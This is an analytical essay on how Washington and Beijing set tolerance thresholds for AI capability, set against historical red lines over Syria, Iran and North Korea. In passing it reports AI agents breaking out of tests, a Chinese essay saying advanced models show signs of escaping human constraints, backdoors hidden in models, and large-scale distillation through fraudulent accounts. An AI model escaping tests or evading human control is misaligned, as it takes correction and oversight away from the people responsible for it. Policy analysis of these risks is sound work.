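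The same committee was far more precise in its February 2024 security requirements for public chatbots and similar services. Developers must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful content, which includes calls to subvert state power. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Officials can check whether a developer meets these thresholds by counting, because chatbots give bad answers far more often than people use them to cause catastrophes, although the round numbers look no more scientific than 10^26.

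The most detailed Chinese limits for catastrophic risks come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. In July 2025 they published a framework with yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, at which a developer should suspend development or deployment. When the laboratory tested recent models, some crossed yellow lines but none crossed a red one. The framework is voluntary, so it does not legally require developers to stop at a red line.

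## What have Washington and Beijing treated as intolerable since 2025?

Since January 2025, the US government has resisted most things it thinks would shrink its AI lead over China, although it has agreed to sell China some powerful chips. Chinese leaders have repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, while their most precise domestic rules cover forbidden content. Neither government has publicly named a level of AI capability it would refuse to let the other reach, so their actions are the best evidence of their thresholds.

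### Washington's hands-off start

Trump dropped the American compute threshold on 20 January 2025 by repealing Biden's order. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in 2024, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump can't have been reacting to DeepSeek's R1, which was released the same day and didn't alarm investors until a week later.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In July the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which called for less regulation and for more American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But it also asked government evaluators to test the most capable models for national security risks, so the administration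 still thought some capabilities needed watching. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

Trump's policy on chip exports was less consistent. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July it allowed the sales again. In December Trump agreed to license the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

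The H20 hadn't changed between April and July, but China had restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had lobbied Trump in person. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to the rare earth negotiations.

### Alarm over an American model

The first AI system to alarm the administration into visible action was an American one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced an early version in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger.

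A threshold based on rivalry alone can't explain that meeting, because no hostile state had the model. The officials were worried about what would happen when someone else got a similar one. They tried to strengthen the banks' defences, which is a way to tolerate a capability they expected to spread.

In May Trump postponed an executive order on AI, reportedly because he feared it would get in the way of the American lead. The federal measures that followed, including September's agreement with AI executives and later guidance on reporting incidents, relied on companies to cooperate. Mythos and the incidents seem to have changed how much the administration wanted to know about dangerous models, but it still did not set a point at which a developer must stop.

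### Copying and open weights

Officials have shown less tolerance for Chinese developers who use distillation to learn from American models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains another model to give similar answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

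Distillation needs far fewer chips than developing the same abilities from scratch, so it can undo part of what export controls achieve. It is also hard to police because each question may look like an ordinary customer's. A White House memo warned about it in 2026, and in June a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, added to the concern about Chinese models.

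By November some politicians were also worried about Americans using Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which American companies have adopted because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. According to The Record, the chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

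The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models, so their threshold depends on who made a model rather than on what it can do. A reasonable security argument for this is that a developer could hide a backdoor in a weak model as easily as in a strong one. But the argument doesn't cover other dangers, such as a model that can help someone make a virus whichever country it comes from.

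### What Beijing has asked for

Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and called for faster work on laws and emergency responses. Three months later Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. China also complained about being left out. When a reporter asked on 16 November 2026 about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups (Zeng 曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

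Two statements in November 2026 suggested that Beijing might do more at home. On 3 November, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, the state planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The same month *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, carried an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

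If the government adopted the essay's view, loss of control would become a full danger threshold. It hasn't yet put that view into a binding rule with a number or a test. A promise of faster legislation doesn't show what the law will forbid, or whether it will apply to the models that Chinese laboratories most want to build.

### Three summits and no agreed limits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the first summit, in Beijing in May, they agreed to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", as reported in People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade talks, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The setting may matter because trade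 negotiators can bargain over AI safety alongside tariffs and chips.

On 24 September, as Xi began talks at the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". In the post, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he added that China wanted the same. Xi seems to have wanted more. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards that day while Trump resisted curbs. Xi also argued that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate.

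Washington and Beijing agreed on two procedures, according to Xinhua's news flash *Urgent* (2026): a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's report still called it artificial intelligence.

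Trump explained his reluctance on 26 September, in remarks reported in KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*. He thought the United States led by at least a year, perhaps two, and that China wanted to stop American progress for that reason. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters. He also ruled out "putting on brakes".

Bessent expected a little more openness. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This needn't contradict Trump, because a government can explain how it checks whether a model will help with a cyberattack without revealing how to build the model. However, a rival may also learn from a detailed test which abilities to aim for.

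A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, had said that the two sides should first use the November talks to agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. It said they should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report.

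If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company by accident, reporting it would require Washington to admit a failure that Beijing might otherwise never trace. Washington would probably do so only if it feared being caught or expected Beijing to be equally candid. If a reporting channel doesn't define an incident, each side can decide afterwards that its own accident didn't qualify.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an official Chinese account, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had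 agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant.

Bessent described a firmer result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called it a major achievement that the leaders want humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then said the agreement covered "major" military actions, which would be a much narrower rule. The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement.

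It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place. The leaders discussed AI, but neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate meeting between officials. Officials need much more time to define an incident than leaders need to agree that guardrails are good.

### Why the leader dislikes a shared limit

A calculating government has a reason to resist some shared limits when it is ahead, even if it expects its rival to obey them. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. The table gives the American lead after 18 months under four arrangements. (The numbers are invented.)

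| Arrangement | American lead after 18 months |
| --- | --- |
| No limit | 12 months |
| The United States alone pauses for 6 months | 6 months |
| Both countries pause for 6 months | 12 months |
| Both stop at a level that the United States will reach in 3 months | None |

In the last row, the United States stops after 3 months, but China may keep going until it reaches the same level after 15. A shared capability threshold therefore lets the follower close the whole gap before it has to stop. A pause of equal length preserves the gap, provided each side can check that the other has stopped.

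Trump's remark about brakes is therefore a good objection to a pause by the United States alone, and to a fixed limit if the lead is worth more than the safety the limit would bring. It is a weaker objection to an equal pause that inspectors could verify. It is no objection to defining an incident, because a definition would not slow anyone's research.

The same reasoning makes Beijing's requests harder to interpret. A government that feared losing control of AI would ask for shared limits, and so would one that only wanted time to catch up.

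### What did the earlier explanations predict?

The predictions in this table are inferences, because most of the theories come from research on other subjects.

| Explanation | What it predicted | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighing costs and odds | Cheaper measures first, and weaker ones when the rival can retaliate | Washington used export controls and relaxed them in 2025 after China restricted rare earths |
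| Estimated hostile intent | More tolerance when relations improve | Washington tightened chip controls three days before a friendly summit |
| Loss aversion | Stubborn defence of an existing lead | Trump refused to "open it up", but licensed the H200 |
| Vulnerability | The weaker country seeks protection sooner | China asked for safeguards and bought few H200s |
| Sense of power | The stronger country sees more danger in its rival | Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" while describing a large American lead |
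| Doubt about responsibility | Limits on who has a capability and on visible inputs | Washington restricted chips and foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers |
| Vivid incidents | New rules if someone has a proposal ready | Incidents led to reporting guidance, and an incident channel followed them |

The theory based on intent explains these events least well. The leaders praised their relationship in Shenzhen, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Under Singer's formula, American officials would have tolerated more Chinese capability if they had concluded that China was less hostile. Instead, they restricted it further. The warmth may have been for show, though, or officials may have felt that intentions could change faster than a lost lead could be recovered, which is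 the commitment problem again.

The evidence for the sense-of-power finding is thin, because Bessent had other reasons to sound worried. He was defending export controls, and he said people were already using Chinese models in cyberattacks. A calculating official could have said the same without exaggerated fear.

Incidents explain the timing of some measures better than their content. The September agreement on a channel followed a summer in which American AI agents broke out of tests, and both governments could see the use of a quick warning. But China had been asking for cooperation long before then, and governments often set up hotlines without a recent accident. The strongest case of an incident influencing timing is still the voluntary guidance on reporting, which followed Anthropic's disclosure in October.

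### What explains Washington's line?

American officials talk about their country's AI lead as something to protect. The White House web page for *ICYMI* (2026), a press release on the Shenzhen trip, has a menu that lists "Lead the World in SI" as the top priority, above the economy and national security. Bessent says keeping the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Prospect theory would predict such language from officials who regard the lead as their starting point. Four explanations could account for the policy behind this language.

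**Ideology** best explains the repeal of Biden's AI order, which Republicans had promised before DeepSeek raised doubts about the American lead. A dislike of regulation also helps to explain why Trump opposes global rules in general, as he did at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If the government's only objection had been Bessent's, that China wouldn't pause, Xi's request for coordination would have given it a reason to explore how to verify a deal. But ideology doesn't explain the export controls, which heavily regulate American companies.

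**Industry lobbying** has more influence on some decisions than on others, because companies want different things. Nvidia gains from selling chips to China, while American model developers gain from rules against distillation and Chinese open weights. Lobbying is a plausible explanation for the return of the H20 and the licence for the H200, but a poor one for November's restrictions on remote access to chips, which reduce Nvidia's potential market. It also doesn't easily explain why the government didn't slow the race when, according to Axios, some laboratories wanted someone to do so.

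Plain self-interest explains the widest range of decisions. If AI brings military and economic power, a country that leads should avoid giving the lead away, protect it with controls that do little harm to its own interests, and warn others about accidents that could spread. It may also sell its second-best chips if this brings in money or keeps the buyer dependent. But this explanation is flexible enough that the administration could have used it to justify banning the H200 too. Self-interest doesn't determine the policy without an estimate of how much each chip would help China.

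**Loss aversion** adds little that self-interest doesn't already explain, and the chip sales count against a strong version of it. Officials who saw any reduction in the US lead as a loss should have been very reluctant to license a chip that could reduce it. They may have believed that the H200 wouldn't reduce the lead. Bessent says that China has ordered few of them and is probably many years behind with its own chips. If officials believed this, the sales are consistent with loss aversion but aren't evidence for it.

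Some decisions fit several explanations equally well. In July 2025 Nvidia's lobbying and China's threat to rare earth supplies both pushed the administration towards allowing the H20, and public statements can't show how much each mattered. November's tighter controls followed spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, but Chinese demand was also low by then, so the restrictions cost American companies less than they once would have. Trump's refusal to "open it up", his most quoted remark on the subject, fits all four explanations and is therefore weak evidence for any one of them.

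Self-interest therefore seems to be the best single explanation of the threshold for rivals, though lobbying also seems important in decisions about chips. Ideology seems to matter more in domestic policy, where the administration has preferred voluntary rules even after incidents unrelated to China.

The explanations imply different American responses if the United States fell behind China. A calculating government would have more reason to favour a shared capability limit, because it would hold China back while American laboratories caught up. Loss-averse officials who still judged the country's position against its former lead would be more likely to gamble on recovering that lead, and might reject a limit that left the two countries level. Officials with an ideological objection would oppose the limit whether the United States was ahead or behind.

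### What explains Beijing's line?

Beijing's appeals for human control would serve its interests even if its officials did not fear the technology. These appeals present China as responsible, attract countries that dislike American dominance and put pressure on the country that would lose most from a fixed limit. Mao's objection to exclusive groups fits this reading, since China would benefit from access to the chips and research those groups share.

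English-language accounts of summits are partly for foreigners, and they record what Xi wants the world to hear. *Qiushi* is better evidence of what the party wants its officials to think, because they are its main readers. Xi's remarks to the Politburo in 2025 also addressed a domestic audience. But *Qiushi*'s editors know that foreign analysts read it closely, and the essay appeared in the same month as the Shenzhen summit, so it may have been a message to Washington as well as a warning to the party.

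China's chip purchases are stronger evidence than its statements. A government that wanted only to close the gap quickly would encourage its companies to buy every H200 they could. Bessent reports very few orders and attributes the low number to China's effort to build its own chip industry. Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips in 2025. If Bessent is right, Beijing has accepted slower progress now to depend less on a supplier that could cut it off. Jervis's theory predicts that a vulnerable state would make this choice, and the choice suggests that dependence on American technology may be one of the things Beijing finds least tolerable.

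Self-interest can explain this too, because a protected chip industry also brings jobs and profits. Loss aversion is an even less certain explanation, because it isn't clear from their public statements whether Chinese officials see American export controls as taking away something they already had or as blocking a gain they had hoped for.

Ideology plays a clearer part in domestic rules. China's specific limits on chatbots include a ban on calls to subvert state power, which the party would want even if AI could never escape human control. Its fears of subversion and of runaway AI may also overlap. The party insists on controlling companies, the military and the press, so it has its own reasons to dislike a system that nobody controls. Its worry about runaway AI could therefore be sincere but different from a Western safety researcher's.

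The promised legislation is a better test of Beijing's stated threshold than any speech. If the law made a leading Chinese laboratory suspend a valuable model because humans might lose control of it, while American laboratories continued, Beijing would be accepting a competitive disadvantage to enforce that threshold. If the law instead tightened control of political content and left the most capable models to voluntary guidance, that would suggest that by "human control" Beijing mainly means control by the party.

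## Do red lines between rival states hold?

A red line between rivals is most likely to hold when both sides can tell when it has been crossed, both understand it the same way, and the side tempted to cross expects to lose more than it gains by crossing. Few lines meet all three conditions. Syria used chemical weapons after the United States warned it not to, North Korea built a bomb that two American presidents had called unacceptable, and the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme led to war. No state has yet enforced a red line on a rival's AI, so any lesson these cases offer for AI is an inference.

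### What both sides can see and agree on

In the 1950s Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining, asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points. They work because each person expects the other to think of them.

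Rival states need focal points because no court can settle what a red line means. Schelling's example was poison gas, which the main armies in Europe didn't use on the battlefield in the Second World War. Both sides could understand "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have required them to guess how much, where and against whom.

By this reasoning, "no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" is a better red line than any threshold based on training operations. A rival has no reason to think that a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations is different in kind from one trained with slightly less. A round number can still become a focal point if enough people copy it, as American states copied 10^26.

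The conditions for a line to hold multiply:

expected cost of crossing = chance that the other side notices × chance that it counts the act as a crossing × chance that it responds × harm from the response

With invented probabilities of 90%, 90% and 50% and a threatened harm of 100, the expected harm to a rival that crosses the red line is about 40, so a rival that would gain 30 by crossing should hold back. If the chance of noticing the crossing falls from 90% to 40%, the expected harm falls to 18 and the rival should cross. Doubling the threatened harm doesn't help if it halves the chance that the government would carry out the threat.

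### Small steps, sudden seizures and new definitions

A fait accompli is a gain that one side takes, leaving the other to accept it or fight. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) defines the term as a series of limited faits accomplis, each too small to be worth a war. Schelling thought such tactics made a commitment look "porous and infirm" (quoted in War on the Rocks). War on the Rocks gives North Korea's small attacks on South Korea as an example.

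Suppose a government retaliates only over a loss of more than 20 units, and its rival takes 5 at a time. If officials measure the total loss since the start, they will act at the fifth step, when it reaches 25. If they get used to each loss before the next, they will never act, because each step is a loss of only 5. Levy's evidence that people are slow to get used to losses suggests that most governments would react eventually.

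Large sudden gains may be a more common problem than slow slicing, at least for territory. In his doctoral thesis, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) collected every land grab since 1918 and found that states gained territory far more often by seizing it in a fait accompli than by threatening the owner into giving it up. He found only a few cases of one state repeatedly taking small pieces from another in peacetime.

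Two-thirds of the land grabs were in a grey area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries. Altman sees a crisis as a search for ways to advance without firing on the other side. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, so the Western powers would have had to use force to drive through. They flew in supplies instead, which left the Soviet Union to decide whether to shoot at the planes.

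Altman says a line invites this kind of manoeuvre when it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or impossible to verify. In AI, a compute threshold is arbitrary, a ban on "highly capable" models is imprecise, a training limit that ignores stolen models is incomplete, and a ban on an algorithm run inside a secret laboratory is probably impossible to verify.

Seizing territory in a grey area is still risky. Colas notes in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* that such seizures have been the most common way to take territory since 1945, even though they frequently lead to armed conflict. Altman's evidence also concerns land, which an army can win back, whereas a government can't recover a secret once a rival has copied it.

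The side that drew a line can also weaken it by changing what it means. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, list excuses that leaders have used to avoid following through on a threat. Leaders may argue that the other side's action wasn't the kind they meant, that the other side made up for it with a concession elsewhere, or that they had already carried out the threat through some minor measure such as boycotting an Olympics. All of these excuses are easier to make when the line is imprecise.

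### Syria's chemical weapons

On 20 August 2012 a reporter asked President Barack Obama whether he might use the military to secure Syria's chemical weapons during its civil war. Obama said his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" (White House, 2012). He did not specify how much movement or use would cross the line, and he warned of "enormous consequences" without saying what they would be.

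In April 2013 the White House told senators that Syria had probably used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. In June it estimated that these early attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and it responded by promising military support to Syrian rebels.

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, reportedly killing more than 1,000 people, including hundreds of children (Global Issues, *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile*, 2025). Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress to approve them. On 4 September he told reporters, "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line." He was presenting an American warning as an international rule, as he had begun to do in April, rather than denying his earlier words (Greenberg, *In Context*, 2013).

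Congress never held a final vote on the strikes. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria agreed. In late September the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to declare and destroy them all. By June 2014 foreign ships had removed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared.

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was false. President Bashar al-Assad's government amended it 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, and used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. A chlorine attack followed in Douma in April 2018. The United States responded to both attacks with air strikes, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). The chlorine attack exploited a gap in the red line, because chlorine has many ordinary uses and Syria did not have to hand over all of it.

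Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In 2026 they found an undeclared cache that included rockets of the type used at Ghouta, Flatoff reports. By September Syria had begun destroying the newly identified materials, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026).

The American threat failed to stop chemical attacks but probably helped to remove most of the weapons, so people who disagree about whether the line worked are often judging different outcomes. A demand to surrender the stockpile would have worked better than a warning about the use of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons, because inspectors could count the stockpile.

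American tolerance of chemical attacks seems to have risen after Syria first crossed the red line. By the summer of 2013, officials had already let several small attacks pass without bombing Syria, and they came close to bombing only after the massacre at Ghouta. But they may also have been cautious because the early evidence was uncertain and the United States had invaded Iraq ten years earlier on mistaken intelligence about its weapons. Tolerance later fell. President Trump ordered strikes within days of the Khan Shaykhun attack, which killed far fewer people than Ghouta.

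### Iran's enrichment

Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a weapon typically needs about 90%. Enrichment gets easier as the percentage rises, so a country with a large stock at 20% or 60% has already done most of the work needed to reach 90%.

Western leaders disagreed about where to draw the line on Iran. Hymans and Gratias write that Obama's red line was an Iranian nuclear weapon, while Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu's was the capability to build one. In Netanyahu's view, having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb is almost equivalent to having a bomb. A weapon is a clearer focal point than a capability, but Iran could assemble one in secret, and it might then be too late to respond.

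At the UN on 27 September 2012, Netanyahu drew a red line on a cartoon of a bomb. He meant that Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to about 20% to make one weapon after further enrichment. The next month, *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh, 2012) cited an estimate that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in as little as two to four months.

The line had some success. International inspectors could measure the stock, and Iran kept it just below the limit by converting some of the uranium into a form that was harder to enrich further. Netanyahu's line didn't cover centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and Iran went on installing them.

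In 2015 Iran accepted a much stricter limit of 3.67% on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in May 2018. A year later, when Iran began to exceed the limits, CSIS's *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* argued that its actions didn't yet justify a red line or a military response. Iran enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April.

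The United States kept its own red line vague. According to Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?*, President Joe Biden promised that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon while he was in office, and his envoy said the United States wouldn't "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort". By 2022 Iran had more enriched uranium than the limit in Netanyahu's warning, yet Israel didn't openly bomb its nuclear sites. In 2024, Noronha's *Blocking the Breakout* was still urging American officials to work out how to identify, declare and enforce a line.

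On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran then had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran wasn't building a weapon. Israel attacked about three years after Iran crossed Netanyahu's line, and the United States attacked before Iran was known to have crossed Obama's. A ceasefire followed within days, but the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

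For years, the American red line on uranium enrichment moved as Iran's program advanced. Officials who had objected to 4.5% enrichment in 2019 were tolerating 60% two years later. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* warns that constantly shifting red lines damages the credibility of the governments that draw them. But the United States demanded an end to all enrichment in 2025, which suggests that officials had not fully adjusted to 60%.

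Iran's reduced ability to retaliate and defend itself explains the timing better. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border, and destroyed many of Iran's air defences. That lowered C and raised s in the rule for when to act, so the threshold fell. Israel's own starting point may never have moved. Iran blamed Israel for an explosion at an enrichment plant in April 2021, which suggests Israel was using more limited measures until an open attack became feasible.

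Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, objects that the early effort to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line. He compares this to Cold War debates over weapons counts, which gave too little attention to what the Soviet Union wanted. The same amount of uranium could be a bargaining chip or a step towards a bomb, so inspectors could verify the stock without settling the main question of what Iran intended to do with it.

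### North Korea's bomb

In November 1993 President Bill Clinton said that North Korea could not be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb. The following spring North Korea removed spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon and could then extract plutonium from the fuel. The Pentagon drew up plans to bomb the site but feared a war that would devastate South Korea, whose capital is within range of North Korean artillery. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors.

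The freeze didn't stop work on uranium at other sites. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled inspectors that December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and began extracting more plutonium. In May 2003 President George W. Bush said the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea. North Korea claimed to have them in February 2005 and tested one on 9 October 2006.

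Bush responded that day with a new red line, warning that the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to others. In April 2008 his administration said that North Korea had helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel had bombed the previous September. That October the United States nevertheless took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism to keep disarmament talks going.

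American officials moved their practical limit for North Korea from having a nuclear bomb to sharing one, and then to being able to reach the United States with one. In January 2017, President-elect Trump wrote "It won't happen!" about a North Korean missile that could reach the United States. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile on 4 July that year. By the time Trump met Kim Jong Un in 2018, most nuclear experts thought it was too late to persuade North Korea to disarm, according to a book roundtable from ISSF, a scholarly forum.

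North Korea is the clearest of the three cases in which a red line moved after each crossing. The official American goal remained complete disarmament, so leaders may have kept their old reference point in speeches while giving up on it in practice. They also had good reason at every stage not to attack, because war on the peninsula would have been catastrophic even before North Korea had a bomb.

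| Case | What the line forbade | Response to the first crossing | Did the drawer's reference point shift? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syria | Moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons | Support for rebels | Probably, until a much larger attack |
| Iran, Israel's line | Enough 20% uranium for one bomb | No open air strikes for about three years | Probably not |
| Iran, American line | A nuclear weapon | The United States attacked before any known crossing | In practice until 2025, then it moved back |
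| North Korea | A nuclear weapon | Sanctions, and a new line against transfer | Yes in practice, no in official statements |

How much a state risks by responding to a violation seems to matter at least as much as the line's reference point. Israel and the United States attacked Iran after its defences had weakened, but nobody attacked North Korea, which could always have retaliated against Seoul. These cases are a biased sample, since people remember the lines that caused a crisis. The line against using nuclear weapons in war has held since 1945, partly because "none" is such an obvious place to stop.

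### Do voters punish leaders who back down?

A leader's public threat may be more believable if voters would punish the leader for not carrying it out. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost. In 1994, Fearon made the idea central to the study of crises, and Tomz provided the first direct evidence for it in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007).

Tomz asked Americans about a country that invades its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out from the start, and others that the president threatened to drive the invaders back and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. This gap grew with the level of escalation, so a leader who moves troops before backing down should lose more support than one who only makes a speech.

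In early 2023 researchers repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people in each of seven democracies: Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. Leaders lost approval in every country, though the average effect was about half the size Tomz had found.

*Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* reports an experiment in which a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it lost support, though less than one who backed down from a threat. This result partly addresses Patell and Guest's worry that American voters might not punish a broken promise of restraint.

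For audience costs to deter a rival, the rival has to know about them. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that another country threatened to remove an American military base by force, then backed down. The respondents guessed whether that country's people would approve of their leader. The share who expected approval was 28.6 points lower than when the leader had made no threat. The drop was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

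The threats also made an attack seem more likely, by 21.8 points when a democracy made them and 23.7 when a dictatorship did. So Americans might take a public threat from Beijing about as seriously as one from a democracy. But the participants were ordinary adults, and intelligence officials may judge a foreign leader's political position differently.

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs, the domestic punishment of leaders who back down from public threats, in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They cite earlier research on twentieth-century crises that found no threat that truly bound a previously uncommitted leader. Leaders usually kept their threats vague so that they could retreat. The public cared more about whether a policy was wise than about whether it matched an earlier speech. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader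 for failing to use it.

In September 2013 Obama admitted that the public opposed a strike on Syria, as Time's *Obama Admits Public Opposition To Syria Strike (Transcript)* records, so dropping the threat was politically easier than carrying it out. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* makes a similar point about North Korea, whose leaders can see that large majorities of Americans would rather avoid a war with it.

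Defenders of the theory reply that the effect is hard to see in the historical record, because leaders who fear being punished for an empty threat won't make one, and historians will then find few leaders who were punished. This is a fair objection to testing the theory by counting punished leaders, but it doesn't explain why leaders choose vague threats even when they are willing to fight.

*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* identifies a more serious gap in Tomz's experiment, which didn't compare the political cost of backing down with that of going to war. Suppose backing down would lose a president 8 points of approval and an unpopular war would lose 15. The president would do better by backing down, despite the audience cost. An audience cost changes the decision only when the two options are otherwise close.

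Audience costs would probably do even less to make most AI red lines credible. Few voters would want to risk war over a training run they had never heard of, and they can't punish a government for backing down from a threat of sabotage it made in private. Audience costs could matter more after a visible disaster, such as a long blackout, if the public was already demanding a response.

### How precise should an AI line be?

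In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose fully automated AI research as a red line for MAIM, a standoff in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They would consider sabotage clearly justified if a rival state had a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation without people. Critics say this kind of research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if this one proved too late.

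They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may not have wanted to cause a blackout outside a war. The case for being vague is also stronger for the response than for what would trigger it. A rival that doesn't know how the other state would retaliate may be more cautious, but Altman's research suggests that a rival that doesn't know exactly what is forbidden will look for a loophole.

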